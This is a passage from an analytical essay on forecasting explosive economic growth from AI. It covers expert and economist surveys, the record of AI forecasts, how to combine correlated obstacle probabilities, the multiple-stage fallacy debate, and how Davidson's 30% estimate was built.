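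That is far less than AI could do in the rapid scenario, where it would have surpassed people at most tasks 20 years earlier. The forecasts are consistent only if companies are slow to use the AI available to them, which the economists did expect. They predicted that generative AI would assist with 24% of work hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050 if progress was rapid, and that 55% of adults would still be in the labour force in 2050.

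The AI in this scenario is as reliable as a human professional and no more expensive, so slow adoption is less plausible than it would be for technology that is expensive, unreliable or hard to fit into existing work. Entrepreneurs could build new companies around such systems without waiting for old ones to reorganise. Laws, customers' preferences and the time needed to build robots could still delay adoption, but two decades would be a long delay.

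The respondents may have had a less advanced world in mind than the rapid scenario describes. In February 2026, the median LEAP expert gave that scenario a 20% chance by 2030. A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave it an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, which implies roughly a 20% chance by 2039. The rapid scenario also requires highly capable robots and sets a lower maximum cost, yet it received the same probability for a date nine years earlier.

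The wording probably explains much of this. Respondents were forecasting which of three descriptions a panel of experts would choose as the closest match to the world in 2030, so the panel could choose "rapid" even if that description didn't fully come true. Karger and colleagues also found that respondents who departed from the descriptions usually imagined faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. The growth forecasts for the rapid scenario may therefore partly describe a world in which most physical work still needs people.

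Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. According to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers objected to how it described a similar question. The panel had predicted what share of experts would choose each scenario, not the probability that the scenario would happen.

The economists disagreed more about the effects of AI than about how capable it would become. Karger and colleagues attributed about 80% of the variation in growth forecasts for 2045 to 2049 to each economist's own uncertainty, 19% to disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario would happen. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the dispute was mainly about AI capabilities. Differences in how respondents pictured each scenario could explain some of the 19%.

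Correcting the capability forecasts would change the growth forecasts very little. If the economists gave the rapid scenario a 50% chance instead of 14% and kept their other views, their probability of growth above 10% would rise from 0.9% to about 2.6%.

### How well such forecasts have done

People have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of the problems in a difficult programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The test had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five, but the forecast was still wrong by about five years.

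The panel made a similar mistake in spring 2026. METR measures the length of the longest software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time. The median expert expected this length to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A summary by Victoria Bazir gives their answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, found with the company's AI. This result is weaker evidence of a mistake than the programming forecast, because events with a 20% chance sometimes happen.

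Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies only one clear underestimate among that year's forecasts, on a cybersecurity test where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend, and others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

It is also hard to know whose forecasts to prefer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared 169 superforecasters and subject experts on 38 questions, all settled by mid-2025, about AI and other risks. The two groups were about equally accurate overall. The institute does not yet know whether people who forecast well over a few years have different views about the long run.

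Older surveys of AI researchers show expectations moving in the same direction. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that 296 machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to reach many milestones sooner than researchers had expected in 2016. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would outperform people at all tasks by 2047.

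Grace and colleagues also asked some of these researchers about the argument for an intelligence explosion, which is that once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Slightly more than half gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct. Their answers assume that AI already does the research, so they are compatible with the much lower unconditional probability in METR's pilot study. The question also did not cover how much of the faster progress would reach the economy.

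### How far to defer to economists

The strongest reason to trust the economists is that they study how technologies spread, which has often taken longer than enthusiasts expected. Superforecasters, who have no professional commitment to growth theory, gave similar answers. Even the AI experts' median for the rapid scenario was only 5.3%. The survey's design does not obviously explain the low figures, since Basil Halperin and Philip Trammell, whose own models allow explosive growth, co-wrote it.

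Selection is a more serious concern. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts and received 121 usable responses, about 2.5%. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less often cited than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. The researchers adjusted the results for experience and location but could not adjust for differences in opinion about AI between respondents and non-respondents. However, the respondents gave their answers some thought, since they took an average of eight hours and had to explain their forecasts.

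The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them. Some economists rejected sustained double-digit growth in a rich country because it has never happened. Past growth is a sensible starting point for a forecast with no assumption about AI, but it is a much weaker guide to the rapid scenario they were asked to assume, because no economy has ever had machines that could replace most workers.

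Economists' models only partly support the survey's low median forecast. Growth stays moderate for decades in some, such as Jones and Tonetti's slower simulations, but becomes explosive in others once machines can do both production and research. The respondents mostly explained their forecasts with historical comparisons and practical obstacles, so the low median does not show that economists have found a flaw in the models with explosive growth.

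The forecasts deserve the most weight for the next few years, when slow adoption and construction are the main limits on growth and past technologies are a reasonable guide. The economists' high forecast for 2030 was 5.5% growth even with rapid AI progress, and the record of AI forecasting gives no reason to expect 30% growth soon. By the 2040s, companies would have had a decade or more to adopt AI and build robots. How well the comparison with electricity holds would then depend on whether AI workers could build and run most of the economy themselves.

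## How to combine the separate estimates into one probability

A forecaster who has a probability for each obstacle also needs to know how the obstacles are related. Erdil and Besiroglu rated five objections "unlikely" (10% to 33%) and four "very unlikely" (1% to 10%) to prevent explosive growth, given AI that can do most or all work. If growth explodes unless at least one of the nine objections holds, these ratings can make explosive growth look either improbable or very likely, depending on how the objections are related.

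### From nine ratings to one number

If the obstacles are independent, learning that one of them holds gives no information about the others. The chance that none holds is then the product of the chances that each one doesn't. At the midpoints of the two ranges, 21.5% and 5.5%, this is

0.785^5 × 0.945^4 ≈ 0.24

If the obstacles overlap as much as possible, the less likely ones occur only when the most likely one does. The chance that none of them occurs is then the chance that the most likely one does not occur.

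| How the obstacles are related | Low ends of the ranges | Midpoints | High ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| They overlap as much as possible | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| They are independent | 57% | 24% | 9% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the result can be worse than if the obstacles were independent. Some obstacles could become more likely as others become less likely. For example, very powerful AI might find ways around shortages of land and energy but also frighten governments into restricting it. At the midpoints, the nine probabilities add up to about 130%, so if the obstacles overlapped as little as possible, at least one would always hold.

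The product also depends on how finely one divides the list of objections. Erdil and Besiroglu treat land, energy and physical capital as one objection. If they had listed the three separately and called each "unlikely", the product would have fallen from 24% to 15% without any new evidence.

Two of the nine objections arguably don't belong in the product. Erdil and Besiroglu say that the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth has no additional force if the other objections don't apply, so the probability that this objection holds when the other eight fail is close to zero. The objection that official statistics would miss the growth matters only if the question is about measured output. Leaving out the first raises the 24% to 25%, and leaving out both raises it to 32%.

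### A cause that several obstacles share

Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles mostly hold or fail together, so multiplying the ratings overstates the chance that at least one holds. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In the first, each "unlikely" obstacle has a 38% chance of holding and each "very unlikely" one a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 5% and 1%. The averages are still 21.5% and 5.5%, but the chance that no obstacle holds is 6% in the first kind of world and 74% in the second. Overall, that chance is 40%, compared with 24% if the obstacles are treated as independent.

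According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the most plausible common cause is how much a very large number of capable AI systems can solve by working in parallel for a long time. If extra intelligence helps a great deal, AI might design cheaper robots, find substitutes for scarce materials and make its own behaviour more reliable. If it helps only a little, those problems would last longer and using AI would bring smaller economic gains, so companies would invest less in automation and governments would find AI easier to restrict.

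Another candidate is σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Poor alignment, slow automation and a preference for human service all leave some tasks to people, and σ determines how much those tasks limit total output. If people keep 10% of tasks, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives a 32-fold rise in output when σ is 0.33 and about a 3,200-fold rise when it is 0.71. A forecaster who is wrong about σ will therefore misjudge several objections at once.

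A forecaster can judge how strong the common cause is by asking how much learning that one obstacle holds should change the estimate for another. In the two-world example, learning that one "unlikely" obstacle holds raises the chance of another from 21.5% to 34%. If the other eight obstacles have all failed to hold, the chance for the last one falls to 9%. A forecaster should assume a stronger common cause than in the example if these changes seem too small, and a weaker one if they seem too large.

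Erdil and Besiroglu's own verdict is "about as likely as not", which covers 33% to 66% and so includes the 40% but not the 24%. They may have had the lower parts of their ranges in mind, which could reconcile their ratings with the verdict without any overlap. With averages of 15% and 4%, assuming independence gives 38%. Adding a common cause that raises these averages to 27% and 7% in half of worlds, and lowers them to 3% and 1% in the rest, gives 49%.

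### How much the research objection matters

The objection that research is harder than expected has little effect on these totals because Erdil and Besiroglu rate it "very unlikely". If the objections are independent, removing this one raises the total only from 24% to 25%. If its probability were 50% instead of 5.5%, the total would fall to about 13%.

The evidence gives roughly even odds that r is below 1 for AI software with a fixed stock of chips. But 50% would be too high an estimate for the objection in the list, because that objection concerns growth of the whole economy, not the pace of AI progress, and requires much more to go wrong.

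An objection about research lowers the final probability less if it shares a cause with the other objections. In the two-world example, the probability of explosive growth is 40% before the research objection is counted. A 50% chance that research becomes too hard in both kinds of world lowers it to 20%. If that chance is instead 90% in the worlds where the other obstacles are also common and 10% in the rest, the average is still 50%, but the probability falls only to 34%. This is because in most of the worlds where research is too hard, the other obstacles would have prevented explosive growth anyway.

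### Several routes to acceleration

Assuming independence makes an outcome look too unlikely when several things must all go right, and too likely when any one of several things is enough. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the loops the odds already mentioned of sustaining acceleration alone: 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If the three were independent, the chance that at least one is strong enough would be

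1 − 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 96.5%

With full overlap, the weaker loops would succeed only in worlds where chip production also succeeded, and the chance would be 80%. Forethought expects the loops to overlap because they would all be weaker if extra intelligence did little to help research. It estimates about 90% for all three together. For software and chip technology without chip production, it estimates about 75%, compared with 82.5% under independence and 65% under full overlap.

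The yes-or-no calculation also ignores the combined effect of the loops, which makes acceleration more likely. Forethought adds up the loops' r values, and progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1. If software and chip technology each had an r of 0.6, neither would be enough alone, but together they would reach 1.2. A forecaster who considered each loop only by itself would wrongly conclude that progress would not accelerate.

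These figures concern the pace of AI progress and leave out regulation and other human decisions, so none of them is a probability of explosive growth.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post by TFD, makes the more general point that someone who lists many routes to an outcome and slightly overestimates the probability of each can make almost anything look probable. TFD notes that people rarely write out this calculation and tend to say only that there are many ways for something to happen, which makes the overestimate harder to spot.

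### The dispute over long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for the opposite habit, in which people divide an outcome into many necessary stages, give each a moderate probability, and multiply these to get a very small number.

The standard example, from *Multiple stage fallacy*, is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75%. The low starting estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump's success surprised many people. The likelier mistake was assuming that a candidate strong enough to pass four stages would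 still have only even odds at the fifth.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's three reasons why multiplying the probabilities of separate stages can give too low an estimate. People don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough when they assume the earlier ones succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so every added stage lowers the result.

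Small doubts about each step compound quickly when the probabilities are multiplied. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of a proposition that is really 90% likely and is divided into two dozen steps. Giving each step a 95% chance yields only 29% overall. To get back to 90%, each step would need about 99.6%, and most people would hesitate to give an estimate that high.

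Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should use the method. Kaufman defends it because writing out the steps forces people to think about each one, and because companies successfully use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers. His defence is fair for the arithmetic but weaker for forecasts of explosive growth, because a company can measure how many people complete each step, whereas nobody has measured any of the steps between automated research and 30% growth.

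The most relevant case is a 2023 essay by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, which ranged from 16% to 95%, and got a 0.4% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043. They gave a 60% chance that suitable algorithms would exist, 40% that AI could learn quickly enough and 16% that running it would be cheap enough. Other steps required that events such as wars not derail AI development.

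Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that most of these are not separate events. A war would make advanced AI harder to build by 2043, but not impossible. Better algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and more capable AI could manage with worse robots. Christiano compares the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above its average by multiplying together each quantity's 1 in 2 chance of being above its own average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is 1 in 2, because a high value for one quantity can offset a low value for another.

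Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had used conditional probabilities, with each step assuming success at the earlier ones. That answers Yudkowsky's first complaint but not Christiano's, because conditioning doesn't correct the mistake of requiring every quantity to be above average. If the five quantities are independent, the fifth still has a one-half chance of being above average after the first four have been, so conditioning gives the same wrong answer.

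Christiano also objected to using one piece of evidence several times. The essay cites the slow progress of self-driving cars as a reason to doubt both the algorithms and the speed of learning. If poor algorithms explain the delay, it is much weaker evidence that learning would be too slow even with good algorithms.

The two sides agreed that their biggest difference was over how much AI would speed up its own development. If automated research works well, it makes nearly all the other steps easier, so it is another common cause of their success. Christiano's criticism of the method is convincing, and later forecasts are far higher than the essay's 0.4%. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave roughly 20% by 2039, although only for non-physical work.

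### Conditioning on earlier steps and counting other routes

You can multiply the estimates if each one is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. The product is then the probability that all the steps happen, which equals the probability of the outcome only if the outcome can't happen any other way.

Suppose a forecaster assigns probabilities to the four steps from automated research to explosive growth: 80% that AI becomes able to do AI research, 50% that progress then accelerates, 60% that the gains reach the rest of the economy, and 60% that nothing else keeps growth below 30%. Multiplying these gives about a 14% chance of explosive growth.

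The forecaster should then imagine a world in which the first two steps have already happened. In that world, AI progress has been accelerating for some time, so AI is probably better at designing robots and solving practical problems than the forecaster assumed when estimating the later steps separately. If that raises each of the last two probabilities to 75%, the product becomes 22.5%. Assuming the earlier steps have happened can also lower an estimate, because a sudden leap in AI might provoke strict regulation or leave companies little time to adapt before a deadline.

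In 40% of cases, AI does the research but progress doesn't accelerate. Growth could still explode in these cases if AI workers become cheap and numerous. If it does in a quarter of them, that adds 10 percentage points and raises the total from 22.5% to 32.5%. The forecaster can add the two figures because the two groups of cases don't overlap. The remaining 20% of cases, in which AI never becomes able to do the research, need a separate estimate.

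These numbers are hypothetical, but the increase from 14% to 32.5% shows how much the omissions can matter. One way to test whether a step is necessary is to ask what would happen if it failed. If failure would only delay the outcome or make it less likely, the step should be included as an influence on the other steps, not as a requirement.

Suppose a forecaster gives the technical steps only a small chance of being complete by 2043. If they are complete by then, they were probably finished shortly before, so most of the chances for a war or recession to delay them have already passed. A further large deduction for such delays would count them twice.

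### Obstacles that slow growth without blocking it

Yes-or-no questions about whether each drag on growth would prevent explosive growth work badly, because several drags together can prevent it even if none could alone, as Matt Clancy argued with the "billion little bottlenecks".

Suppose there are five possible drags on growth. Each has a 30% chance of occurring, and each would reduce growth by a quarter if it occurred. The table shows the chance that growth still reaches 30%.

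| Growth with no drags | Number of drags it can absorb | Chance if the drags are independent | Chance if all occur together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 | 53% | 70% |
| 60% | 2 | 84% | 70% |
| 100% | 4 | 99.8% | 70% |

A forecaster who treated each drag as a blocker would get 17% in every row, and one who ignored the drags because none is a blocker would get 100%. The right answer depends on how much growth there would be without the drags, which yes-or-no ratings don't include.

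Overlap also has a less predictable effect on drags than on blockers. If growth can absorb only one drag, overlap makes explosive growth more likely, because more possible worlds then have no drags. If growth can absorb two or more, overlap makes it less likely, because independent drags rarely occur together in large enough numbers to prevent it.

A simulation can handle both problems. The forecaster chooses a growth model and a range for each uncertain quantity, such as r, σ, the cost of robots and the delay before new equipment comes into use. A computer draws one value for each, calculates the path of growth and repeats this thousands of times. The estimate is the share of runs in which output grows by 30% in some year. Each run uses the same value of σ wherever it appears in the model, which accounts for that overlap. The forecaster has to build other connections into the draws, such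 as a link between expensive robots and slow construction.

The result still depends heavily on the chosen ranges, as the 49% in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* did. A simulation also omits the same factors in every run, so if the model has no regulation, 200,000 runs contain no more information about regulation than one does. The most useful approach is probably to simulate the quantities that economists can measure, and to judge political decisions and whatever the model omits separately.

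### What Davidson's 30% means

Davidson's 2021 estimate of about a 30% chance of explosive growth by 2100 is a good example of a short chain that includes alternative routes and doubt about the theory. Davidson's appendix shows that the estimate is unconditional, although people often quote it as conditional on advanced AI, and Erdil and Besiroglu describe it that way.

Davidson started with the chance of a "virtual worker" by 2080, meaning AI that can do any remote job as well as an excellent human worker. The date leaves two decades for growth to respond. The estimate combines three sources:

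| Source | Chance by 2080 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's model of when the necessary computation becomes affordable, with Davidson's adjustments | 50% | 0.70 |
| A survey of AI researchers | 45% | 0.15 |
| Davidson's earlier estimate from comparable historical developments | 15% | 0.15 |

The weighted average is 44%, which Davidson rounded to 45%.

Davidson next asked whether AI that could replace human workers would tend to cause explosive growth, and compared two families of theories. In idea-based theories, growth comes ultimately from research, and such AI leads to explosive growth when the parameters have realistic values. In accumulation theories, growth comes from building up equipment and skills, and the effect of AI is less clear. Davidson gave the idea-based theories about 80% of the weight because they explain both the long acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth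 since.

Davidson then raised the 80% to 90% because many of the other theories also predict explosive growth with such AI. He lowered it back to 80% in case none of the theories works in an economy where machines can replace people entirely. Allowing a 25% chance of an unforeseen bottleneck reduces the estimate to 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Davidson had done very little research on such bottlenecks, and would have said about 75% if asked directly for the probability of explosive growth given such AI.

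Putting the parts together gives

0.45 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.02 ≈ 0.28

The second term is a 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI, for instance from computer emulations of human brains. The total rounds to 30%.

After the correction, Davidson's estimate of the chance of explosive growth if advanced AI arrives is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's. Davidson's is about 60%, and theirs is about 63%, assuming the AI has an 80% chance of arriving. The comparison in the opening section took their description at face value, which made Davidson look far more sceptical than they are about what the AI would do. The unconditional estimates differ, at 30% and 50%, mainly because Davidson thought in 2021 that the AI was much less likely to arrive in time. If Davidson's method used an 80% chance of arrival instead of 45%, it would give 48%.

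The two estimates don't use quite the same definition of explosive growth. Davidson's 30% estimate is for income per person growing by more than 30% a year for over a decade, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu require only one year of such growth in world output. A single year is easier to achieve, so Davidson would presumably give it a higher probability.

Davidson doesn't treat his 30% estimate as precise, and says it might have been 15% or 60% on a different day. The report's main text gives a more cautious "more than 10%", which comes from multiplying a chance of more than 30% that the AI arrives in time by a chance of more than a third that it then causes explosive growth. This figure is a lower bound, so it doesn't conflict with the 30% estimate.

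### Doubt about the model itself

A correct calculation can still give a bad forecast if its model doesn't apply. Davidson discusses two statistical approaches with extreme results. One assumes that growth varies around a fixed long-run average. When economists fitted such models to data since 1900, they got average growth of about 2% with a standard deviation of 1%, which puts explosive growth more than 25 standard deviations from the average. The other is David Roodman's model, which extends the acceleration of the past 12,000 years. Its median date for the start of explosive growth is 2043, and it gives a 90% chance that explosive growth starts by 2065.

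One approach puts the probability at practically zero and the other above 90%. Neither figure comes from evidence about AI. The first model cannot represent a lasting acceleration, however much the data might support one, and the second assumes that extra output still leads to a larger workforce, which stopped being true around 1880. An average of the two would depend almost entirely on the chosen weights (equal weights would give about 50%), so it is better to ask when each model would apply. The first is the better guide unless AI can replace workers. If it can, the workforce could grow with output again, and the second becomes more relevant.

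Doubt about a model matters most when its answer is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the chain behind the 0.4% estimate is the wrong way to divide up the problem, and that the true probability would then be 20%. The overall estimate becomes

0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2.4%

That is six times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the method is wrong. Allowing for that possibility also lowers very high estimates. If a growth model gives a 95% chance of explosive growth but has only a 70% chance of applying, and the probability of explosive growth is 10% if it doesn't apply, the overall estimate is about 70%.

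The hard part is setting the fallback probability, because it applies if the forecaster's best model is wrong. Davidson suggests that someone who distrusts every theory should remember that growth has risen greatly several times, for reasons people still dispute. This history supports a fallback well above zero, but it is little help in judging whether growth would pass 30% this century.

### Pooling models with surveys

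Before averaging a model's result with a survey's, a forecaster has to check that both estimate the probability of the same event. The surveys described earlier did not include a question about the chance that world output rises by 30% in some year this century. If a model's probability is conditional on the AI arriving, the forecaster must also multiply it by the chance of that arrival before averaging it with an unconditional forecast.

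The usual method is a weighted average like Davidson's. It makes sense when each source represents a different account of how the world works and only one is right. Changing the weights can affect the result less than people expect. If Davidson had weighted the three sources equally, the chance of a virtual worker by 2080 would have fallen from 44% to 37%, and the final estimate from 28% to 23%. Using Cotra's own best guess of 70% instead of 50% would have changed the final estimate more, raising it to about 36%.

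Another method averages the odds instead. For two equally weighted sources, it multiplies the odds and takes the square root. This method gives more influence to estimates close to 0% or 100%. The table compares the methods for a model estimate of 60% and three hypothetical surveys.

| Survey result | Average of the probabilities | Average of the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 38% |
| 5% | 32.5% | 22% |
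| 0.1% | 30% | 4% |

Choosing between averaging the probabilities and averaging the odds hardly matters when the survey gives 20%, but it matters enormously when the survey gives 0.1%. Averaging the odds is reasonable if the respondents had good grounds for distinguishing 0.1% from 5%. Growth surveys give little reason to think they did, because the near-zero probabilities come from fitted bell curves, not from the respondents. A plain average of the probabilities is therefore safer for explosive growth, with a modest weight for surveys that didn't ask about it directly.

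Models and surveys also share evidence. Survey respondents may have read the models, and Davidson's model uses a survey of AI researchers. Davidson relies on the same kind of growth theory as Erdil and Besiroglu, so their similar conditional estimates do not independently confirm that theory.

Counting the same evidence twice can change an estimate substantially. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and reads two analyses, each of which would justify doubling the odds. The probability should rise to 50% if the analyses use separate evidence, but only to 33% if the second repeats the evidence in the first.
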